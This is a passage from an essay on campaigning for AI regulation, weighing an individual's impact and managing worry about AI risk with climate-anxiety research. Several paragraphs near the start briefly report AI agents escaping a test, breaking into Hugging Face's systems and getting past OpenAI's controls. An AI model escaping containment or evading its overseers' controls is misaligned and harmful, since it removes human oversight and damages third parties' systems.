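Their employers soon went further, at least in words. In an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams.

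The employees probably influenced the language, since Amodei's title repeats theirs, but his reasons were mostly about events. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since the summer, and cited the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew 153 million views in 36 hours. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says the attack and the resignation did the most to build support for action in Congress.

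Company self-interest is harder to rule out as a motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Slowing every company down can benefit the leader. A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it accepts a delay alone, because doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of training, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It says it will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. In a trial, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next one.

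The delay is small compared with the acceleration that METR measured. Even if it had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks (smaller research projects in fact continued), the company, at twice its former pace, would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress in a year instead of 104. Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after its agents got past its controls, the Associated Press reported, but there is little sign that campaigners caused that pause.

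OpenAI has only partly kept Altman's promise about evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

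That voluntary accord, which six companies signed in September, is the Trump administration's alternative to binding rules. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump still refuses to slow AI down, saying the US must stay ahead of China. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

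Campaigners have had their clearest success in the states. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) describes the years of lobbying that preceded SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to be more open about catastrophic risks. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April. When Republicans in Congress tried to override state AI laws in 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. This year's attacks can't explain these events, which came before them.

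California's law has also influenced later proposals. It defines a catastrophe partly by serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. According to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers uses the same two thresholds. It looks as though incidents made politicians and companies willing to act this year, while earlier campaigns gave them wording and rules to use. For this reason, Wiblin, who expects another shocking incident, wants people to draft good legislation before it happens.

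The new Congress meets in January. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin thinks that without an override, Congress can still pass measures that are already popular in both parties, attach others to spending bills that a president can't easily veto, question nominees, and make company staff testify under oath. Senator Bernie Sanders hopes to persuade Trump himself. He told McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day" (*Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

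People who want a law disagree about what it should require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successor. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced development until a new agency has written safety rules. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

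### What one person's share might be worth

Suppose 100,000 people campaign for a law. Together they raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. If it passes, it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage point. The average campaigner's share is then:

*0.01 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8 expected lives saved*

That would be a remarkable effect for a few letters and an afternoon's march. But the effects of the campaign and of the law are both guesses, and the calculation assumes the law does no harm.

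| Assumption changed | Expected lives saved per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| The campaign raises the law's chance by 0.1 points | 0.08 |
| The law lowers the risk by 0.01 points | 0.08 |
| Both of these | 0.008 |
| The law has a 40% chance of *raising* the risk by 0.1 points instead | 0.16 |
| That chance is 60% | −0.16 |

The Michigan experiment allows a rough estimate of the campaign's effect. If 20 Republican senators each had a 20% chance of voting to override a veto, independently of one another, the chance that at least 11 would do so is less than 0.1%. If calls from constituents had the full Michigan effect and raised each senator's chance by 12 points, to 32%, the chance of success in the Senate would still be only about 3%, and the House would also have to vote. Real senators follow their party and one another, so the true figure is hard to predict.

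No experiment can show how much a law would lower the risk of extinction. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be a hundredth of the risk for someone who puts the total at 10%, but all of it for someone who puts the total at 0.1%.

A safety law could also do harm. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, warns that a president with wide powers to shut down models could use those powers against companies whose models produce content he dislikes. It wants a clear threshold for action and a hearing before a judge. A law might also slow only the companies that obey it, leaving a less careful company ahead.

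Because 8 billion is so large, the formula makes almost any campaign look worthwhile, even campaigns for opposite laws. It is more useful for comparing options than for justifying one. Before recruiting anyone, a campaigner should know why her law is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it.

### Reasons not to campaign

Some critics think fear of AGI draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. A writer at Arc Digital argues that apocalyptic fantasies are a useful distraction for anyone who opposes proven ways of regulating technology. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein goes further and says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming, only a risk from the people who control AI.

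Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The two causes could still compete for a place in a bill, because legislators' time is limited, but a single bill could also address both. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) argues that AI threatens to speed up surveillance, war and inequality, and calls for a halt to new data centres for the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety and the environment.

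In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity. After a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give ordinary regulation time to adapt. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong, to restrictions on who may build AI. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile.

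Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the employment figures well. It fits the July attack less well, since agents can break into a company that has never adopted them, and an AI company can use a new model to build the next one within days. They could answer that the attack was a security failure and calls for better security. Many measures would make sense to both sides, such as compulsory reporting of serious incidents. The two sides disagree mainly over whether governments should ever stop a company from training a model. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can still campaign for many measures, but not for a pause.

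Slowing AI also postpones its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* (Frazier, 2025) adds that letting companies experiment may be the best way to discover how to reduce the risks. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and the law in the example delayed it by six months, 5 million people would die whom AI would have saved. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 8 million lives, so the net gain would be 3 million, and each campaigner's share would fall from 0.8 lives to 0.3. If the delay were a year, the law would do more harm than good. Campaigners need to answer this objection, for example by arguing that the law might lower the risk by more than 0.1 points or that future generations count too.

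The objection that China would overtake the US is strongest if the US alone stops developing AI. Campaigners usually answer that they want an international agreement, and that extinction would be as bad for China as for anyone else. Wiblin thinks the US could persuade China with technical evidence or trade concessions or, if necessary, resort to threats and sabotage. Threats and sabotage might start a conflict, so they are a poor answer to people who worry about safety. Some other measures would appeal both to people who fear China and to people who fear AI. One is a law requiring American companies to protect their models better, since Wiblin thinks China may already be able to steal them.

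### Asking for something that somebody can grant

A call for action is unlikely to work if nobody in particular could carry it out. In November, Meta's head of AI warned that superintelligence was arriving and called on the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". The statistician Will Fithian complained that the executive never said what those actions were, or that Meta would take any of them. Many ordinary people write posts with the same fault, and they have less influence than the head of AI at Meta.

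*Demand Federal Regulation of AI* is a page on 5 Calls, a website that helps Americans telephone Congress. The site also has a page on supporting the AI Kill Switch Act. Almost any politician can say she favours regulation, but a caller who asks whether she will co-sponsor a particular bill can check her answer a month later. Similarly, Altman's promise of employee-like access was specific enough for outsiders to see that OpenAI had not fully kept it.

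Other warning signs are that a group talks only to people who already agree with it, puts all its effort into persuading a politician who has publicly made up his mind, or describes every setback as proof that it should do more of the same. A group may also win without changing much, as when a town refuses a data centre and the company builds it in the next county.

Which kind of action to take depends mostly on what a person can do that others can't. A machine-learning engineer should consider full-time work first, and someone already inside an AI company should find out what its managers have promised and whether they are doing it. A donor might pay for work that larger funders can't support. Someone with two hours a month could write to an undecided state legislator about a specific bill, include a story from her own work, and ask the office after three months what has happened to the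 bill. If no one there remembers her letter, she can try a visit or a different legislator.

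## Worry, and when it helps

Someone can work through all of these questions, decide that there is little she can do about AI, and still lie awake over it. On one view her worry is then a mistake, even if the danger is real. The argument runs like this:

1. Only the action that worry leads to can justify it.
2. Worry costs wellbeing and attention.
3. If worry leads to no action, it changes no outcome.
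4. Worry that leads to no action therefore has a cost and no benefit.

Worry can take up more time than it seems to. Half an hour a day adds up to about 180 hours a year, or more than four working weeks. Someone who spent two hours a month writing to their legislators would take over seven years to use that many hours.

### Worry, fear and problem-solving

*When worry about climate change leads to climate action* (Bouman, Verschoor and colleagues, 2020) defines worry as an active emotional state in which a person has repeated anxious thoughts about something bad that might happen. Concern is less emotional, since someone can judge AI an important problem without feeling troubled by it. Perceived risk is an estimate, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Fear is more intense than worry and more likely to overwhelm people.

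Worry can feel like problem-solving because both involve thinking hard about a threat. A translator solving a problem might notice that her rates fell by a tenth this year, list the clients who still pay well, and decide to ask two of them for more work. Then she can stop thinking about it. If she is worrying, she asks what will happen if the agencies stop calling, then if she can't retrain, then whether she will lose the flat, and an hour later she is worrying about the agencies again.

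Psychologists also distinguish ways of coping by their aim. In problem-focused coping, a person tries to change the threat. In emotion-focused coping, she tries to change how she feels, and in meaning-focused coping, she draws on what she values to live with a threat she can't remove. A nurse worried about AI might write to her legislator, go for a run, or remind herself that her patients need her this week whatever happens in 2030. Lewis's advice about the atomic bomb was mostly meaning-focused.

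The argument against useless worry is only about whether worry helps solve the problem itself. If the nurse's worry leads her to ring a friend and she sleeps better afterwards, it has done some good, even though it has had no effect on AI.

### What might justify worry besides action

The third premise is hard to apply at the time, because worry can come months before the action it leads to. A student who starts worrying about AI in March may not act on it until November, when she chooses a different master's degree, so in June her worry would have looked useless.

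This defence gets weaker the longer the worry leads to no action. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all worriers have a 10% chance each month of finding something useful to do, and the other half never will. After six months without finding anything, the chance that a worrier belongs to the first half has fallen from 50% to about 35%. After two years it is about 7%. So someone who began to worry last month can reasonably wait to see what comes of it, but someone who has worried since 2024 and done nothing probably needs to change something.

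Other people deny that worry has to be useful. A widow's grief doesn't bring her husband back, but nobody thinks her grief is a mistake. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it suits its object, as fear suits danger. If AGI has a real chance of killing everyone, some fear of it is fitting even if the fear achieves nothing, so the first premise is false as it stands.

But a fear can be fitting without being worth rehearsing. A man who is frightened while he waits for a biopsy result understands his situation, and repeatedly imagining the worst won't help him understand it any better. That a fear is fitting justifies feeling it, but is a much weaker reason to spend half an hour a day worrying.

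It also doesn't oblige anyone to feel afraid. One participant in an online discussion of AI risk was troubled that he wasn't more frightened, as if his calm proved that he didn't really believe in the danger. When he tried picturing the catastrophe, he felt something closer to quiet sadness than panic, which seems as fitting a response as any.

Voicing concern can also spread it. Wiblin argues that people learn which views are reasonable from those they trust, so opinions about AI spread quickly once somebody speaks up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides a little evidence for this. It matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after attending a public lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who put it at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. They also agreed more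 strongly that the risk should be a global priority.

These people were unusually worried before the event, and a poll taken before and after it can't separate the effect of the speakers' arguments from the influence of a worried audience. Raising an estimate also isn't the same as acting on it. Still, the result makes it plausible that people can change one another's views in an evening.

People can pass on concern without losing sleep themselves, and a calm speaker may well be more convincing. A listener who becomes worried suffers from it too, and she may have no more idea of what to do than the speaker. It is kinder and more useful to mention something she could do along with the danger.

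### Studies of anxiety about AI

Researchers have started to measure anxiety about AI, but mostly in forms that have little to do with AGI. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, the largest recent survey here, used answers from 3,270 adults in January 2025. On a scale from 21 to 147, the average score was 69.6, somewhat below the midpoint of 84. Scores varied widely (standard deviation 32.6) and were highest among groups that included women, older people and the retired. Retired people have no job to lose, so fear of unemployment can't be the whole explanation.

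*Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* describes a similar scale, which covers four worries: learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse and unpredictable social effects, and machines that seem too human. Someone who dreads a training course on AI could therefore score high. Uğur and Dursun (2025) came closer to the fears behind AGI forecasts in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, where they asked 1,151 adults about nine attitudes, including fear that machines will revolt.

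The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* defines the condition as fear and stress that come from too little understanding of AI or too little control over it. It cites an argument that people are anxious because they misunderstand the technology, for instance by forgetting that humans are involved in how it works. Misunderstanding may explain many people's anxiety, but it doesn't explain well why some AI company employees who know the systems well are alarmed. Lack of control seems a better explanation for them.

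Uğur and Dursun surveyed people only once, so their study can't show whether anxious people go on to do anything useful. The better evidence on that question is about climate change.

### What climate worry leads to

Bouman and colleagues used data from the European Social Survey, whose interviewers visited 44,387 people at home in 22 European countries and Israel between August 2016 and December 2017. The interviewers asked how worried people were about climate change, how responsible they personally felt for reducing it, how they used energy, and whether they supported three policies. The average level of worry was almost exactly "somewhat worried". The main analysis covers the 38,546 people who answered every question.

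More worried people reported doing more and supported more. Bouman and colleagues think this happens partly because worry makes people feel responsible, and the link between those two was fairly strong, at 0.41. Multiplying it by the link between responsibility and each action gives the part of the association that runs through responsibility:

| Action or policy | Direct link with worry | Link through responsibility | Total |
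|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy an efficient appliance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Saves energy in daily life | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Supports taxing fossil fuels | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Supports subsidies for renewables | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Supports banning the least efficient appliances | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

A total of 0.10 means that people who are one standard deviation more worried (about one step on the five-point scale) score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on the action. The figures allow for how much people care about nature. By these figures, only about half of the link between worry and household behaviour is indirect for appliances, and less than half for saving energy, although Bouman and colleagues describe the link as mostly indirect.

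All of these links are small. People who are "very" worried instead of "somewhat" worried score about a sixth of a step higher on a six-point scale of how often they save energy. Worry, responsibility and caring about nature together account for only 6 to 9% of the differences between people. Two of the five measures are about behaviour, and one of those is about what a person *would* buy. The study therefore somewhat supports the idea that worry leads to action, but many people could still worry and do nothing.

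People also need to think that acting will work. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* (2021) used the same survey and found that the link between worry and saving energy varied with what people expected such efforts to achieve.

Anxiety strong enough to be unpleasant doesn't seem to stop people from acting, at least on average. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people in Britain who were more concerned or more anxious about the climate took more private action and did more activism. Anxiety explained part of the link between concern and action, and the pattern was much the same at every age.

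### Whether acting makes people feel better

If action relieves worry, a worried person has a reason to act besides any good she does. People usually cite *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022) for this effect. The study covered 284 adults in the US aged 18 to 35, with an average age of 23. Of these, 79% were women, more than half were graduate students, and 29% had scores that suggested major depression.

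The researchers studied two sides of climate anxiety: distressing thoughts and feelings, and trouble with work or social life. The review *Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat* reports that both were linked to more symptoms of general anxiety, but only the second was linked to more symptoms of depression. The link between distressing thoughts about the climate and depression was weaker among people who took part in collective action, but not among those who took individual action.

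Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, attributes the benefit to companionship. In Medical Xpress' *Collective action helps young adults deal with climate change anxiety* (2022), she says that students in a group have like-minded people to talk to and feel less isolated. If she is right, joining a choir might help as much as joining a campaign, although choir members would be less likely to want to talk about the climate.

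The link between anxiety and depression can be weaker among activists even if activists are no happier than other people. Suppose that non-activists score 4 for depression if they have little climate anxiety and 10 if they have a lot, while activists score 7 either way. Activism would then remove the link by making very anxious people less depressed and relaxed people more depressed.

This may be why other studies seem to find the opposite. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the people most engaged in activism worried more than the others and felt more able to make a difference, but their mental health was worse. The paper suggests that constant preoccupation with the crisis is psychologically harmful.

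Neither result can show what causes what. Activism might protect people from depression, but depressed people may also lack the energy to go to meetings. Or suppose a campaign makes 20 of its 100 recruits depressed, and they leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would miss the harm. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* reports that most of the evidence comes from a single point in time, so nobody knows whether distress usually comes before or after action. It adds that activism can bring burnout and hostility from other people.

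A better test would be to offer places in a campaign group to a random half of a few hundred worried people and compare the two halves a year later. Until somebody does this, the claim that action cures anxiety is a reasonable guess, but too weak a reason to join a campaign whose aims one doubts.

### How far the comparison with climate goes

Someone worried about the climate can insulate her loft and cut emissions slightly, but few people can do anything equivalent about AI, since giving up a chatbot does almost nothing to slow a laboratory. The household behaviour in the European survey is therefore a poor guide to worry about AGI, and the findings about policies and collective action are more relevant.

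Collective action on AI is also harder to find. Many towns have an environmental group that meets weekly, but someone worried about AI may find only an online chat where everyone else is just as frightened. If collective action helps by providing company, that kind of company could help less or even make things worse.

Climate scientists agree about the main danger, which grows gradually, so each cut in emissions does some good. AI researchers still dispute whether the danger exists, and a campaign that achieves 90% of its goals might make almost no difference to a catastrophe that depends on a single system. This makes it harder for a worried person to believe her efforts count. But someone whose main fear is losing her job to AI has more options than most people worried about the climate, because she can retrain or save more without persuading anybody.

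### Alarm as a habit

Some of the sharpest critics of worry about AI take the danger seriously themselves. In 2022, a member of the online AI-risk community who writes as Valentine argued that many of its members had become addicted to alarm. He wrote from experience. At his worst, in 2015 and 2016, everything he did seemed to affect humanity's survival, and he came close to severe depression and suicide.

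The body's emergency response, such as a pounding heart and quick breathing, helps someone who has to run from an attacker. Valentine says that if someone is afraid of AI and nothing she does in the next few minutes will affect whether she survives, her body is reacting to something that isn't there, even if her beliefs about AI are correct.

He then explains why people stay in this state by comparing it to alcoholism. In his account, a drinker drinks to distract himself from a feeling he can't bear, but the cause remains, so he drinks again. Valentine thinks intense thinking about AI can similarly distract people from some older pain. He advises them to notice what they feel in their bodies, a few seconds at a time, until the thoughts no longer feel compelling. He believes that until then, their efforts on AI will tend to make matters worse.

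Several readers thanked Valentine for the essay, and one wished she had read it in 2018. Others said nothing in it resembled their own lives, because they expected AGI to kill everyone but weren't panicking. For them, the belief can't simply be a product of panic. Another reader objected that the argument would work against anything people care about, since Valentine treats the wish to dispute it as a further symptom. This means readers can't test the argument by disagreeing with it, because he would count their disagreement as evidence for it.

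The most important practical objection was that people have always done good work while frightened or unhappy, and that waiting to be healed can itself become a trap. Valentine replied that he didn't want people to resolve every trauma first, but he still saw basically no point in someone working on AI risk before dealing with this particular pattern, or at least learning to stop it from taking over. That is a strong claim to rest on personal experience. It needs evidence like the test one reader proposed, which would give the same research problem to an alarmed group and a calm one and see which made more progress.

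His test of whether an emergency is real also has a counterexample. Suppose a prisoner is locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one a second takes nearly 28 hours. The prisoner is right to feel urgency, even though no particular minute matters much. A defender of Valentine answered that a racing heart would still not help her, because the task calls for patience. Both points seem right. Urgency can be a correct judgement about how to spend the coming days, even if panic is a bad state to spend them in.

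Valentine argues convincingly that months of alarm are bad for people and probably for their judgement, and that some people can't tell they are alarmed. The stronger claim, that alarm about AI is mostly about something else, is supported only by anecdotes. Even someone whose fear did begin in childhood could be right about AI, because the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known believers that AGI will end in disaster, thinks naming particular years is harmful. He has written that in his experience timelines are "not great for one's mental health", and he worried that other people might cope with them even less well than he did. This is one man's impression, but it comes from someone who doesn't want people to ignore the danger.

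A reader illustrated the remark with a game of Russian roulette that you must play every Thanksgiving, where the number of bullets depends on the state of technology. You could try to calculate the year of your death, or you could look for a way out of the game. The reader acknowledged that an escape plan might depend on the date, but thought the calculation would otherwise mostly cause dread.

### Deciding what to do with a worry

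A worried person can use all this without settling whether worry is ever justified. She needs a way to tell whether a particular worry can help her.

1. **Write down the feared event.** "AI is going to ruin everything" is too vague to act on. "I will lose most of my translation work by the end of 2028 and be unable to pay the rent" is specific enough.
2. **Ask whether any available step bears on it.** The step should be something she could start within a month, with the time, money and skills she has, and she should be able to say how it would make the event less likely or less harmful.
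3. **Schedule the step or drop the question.** A step needs a day and a length of time. If there isn't one, she leaves the question alone until one of her review triggers occurs.
4. **Get clinical help if worry is damaging sleep or work.** She can do this at any point, without finishing the other steps.

One person may have several worries that need different treatment:

| Feared event | Available step | What she does |
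|---|---|---|
| Her translation work dries up by the end of 2028 | Ask two clients about legal work; build up three months' spending | Sends the emails on Tuesday at ten; sets up a monthly transfer |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | Write to an undecided legislator about a named bill | Spends two hours on it on the first Saturday of the month |
| AGI arrives in 2027 instead of 2031 | None, since her plans would be the same | Leaves it until a trigger occurs |

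People can drop a question and still think about it sometimes, as most people will. Therapists often ask patients to postpone their worries to a fixed time of day. Someone who starts worrying at midnight can write the thought down and return to it at five the next afternoon, when it often seems less pressing. It also helps to remove whatever keeps prompting the thought, such as a news alert or a group chat about forecasts.

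A therapist can help a patient sleep without sharing her view of AI or talking her out of it. Some people never seek help because they think anyone who understood the situation would feel as they do. One of Valentine's readers knew two people whose dread about the environment looked to him like an anxiety disorder. Blaming the state of the planet for their dread kept them from seeking treatment and sent them back to the news that upset them. Poor sleep that lasts for weeks, or work left undone, is reason enough to see a doctor. Anyone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or the emergency services straight away.

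### How the procedure goes wrong

People may choose a step because it relieves their worry. Signing a petition takes a minute and feels like progress, which can remove the pressure to do anything harder. Laelia Benoit, who worked on the American climate study, describes students who said that they did nothing, or "just" recycled, or spoke up online without changing how they lived. In the Yale Daily News article *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety*, she links this contradiction to their distress, so token action may not bring lasting relief. People can check their motives by asking whether a step would still be worth taking if it did nothing for their mood. They can also write down beforehand the result they hope for, such as a reply from a legislator's office, and look for it later.

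Guilt can take the place of work. Someone who had talked to a few hundred people as they came to take such risks seriously said that some began to agonise over buying a cup of cocoa, wondering whether it meant they didn't care, since the money could help to save the world. The price of the cocoa would make no difference to AI, and an evening spent feeling guilty about it is a bigger loss than the money. Someone in this position should decide once how much time and money she will give, put it in the calendar, and treat the rest as her own. If she keeps missing the Saturday she set aside, she will achieve more by making a smaller commitment that she can keep.

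The procedure can also relieve worry so well that people stop acting on the risk. After a few weeks of better sleep, a machine-learning engineer may feel that AI has become less dangerous and let her application to a safety team lapse. But she is calmer because she changed her routine. No AI company has done anything differently, so her reasons for applying are as good as before. People who rely on worry for motivation are especially likely to stop at this point, which is why the step belongs in a calendar, where it will come up again however they feel that day.
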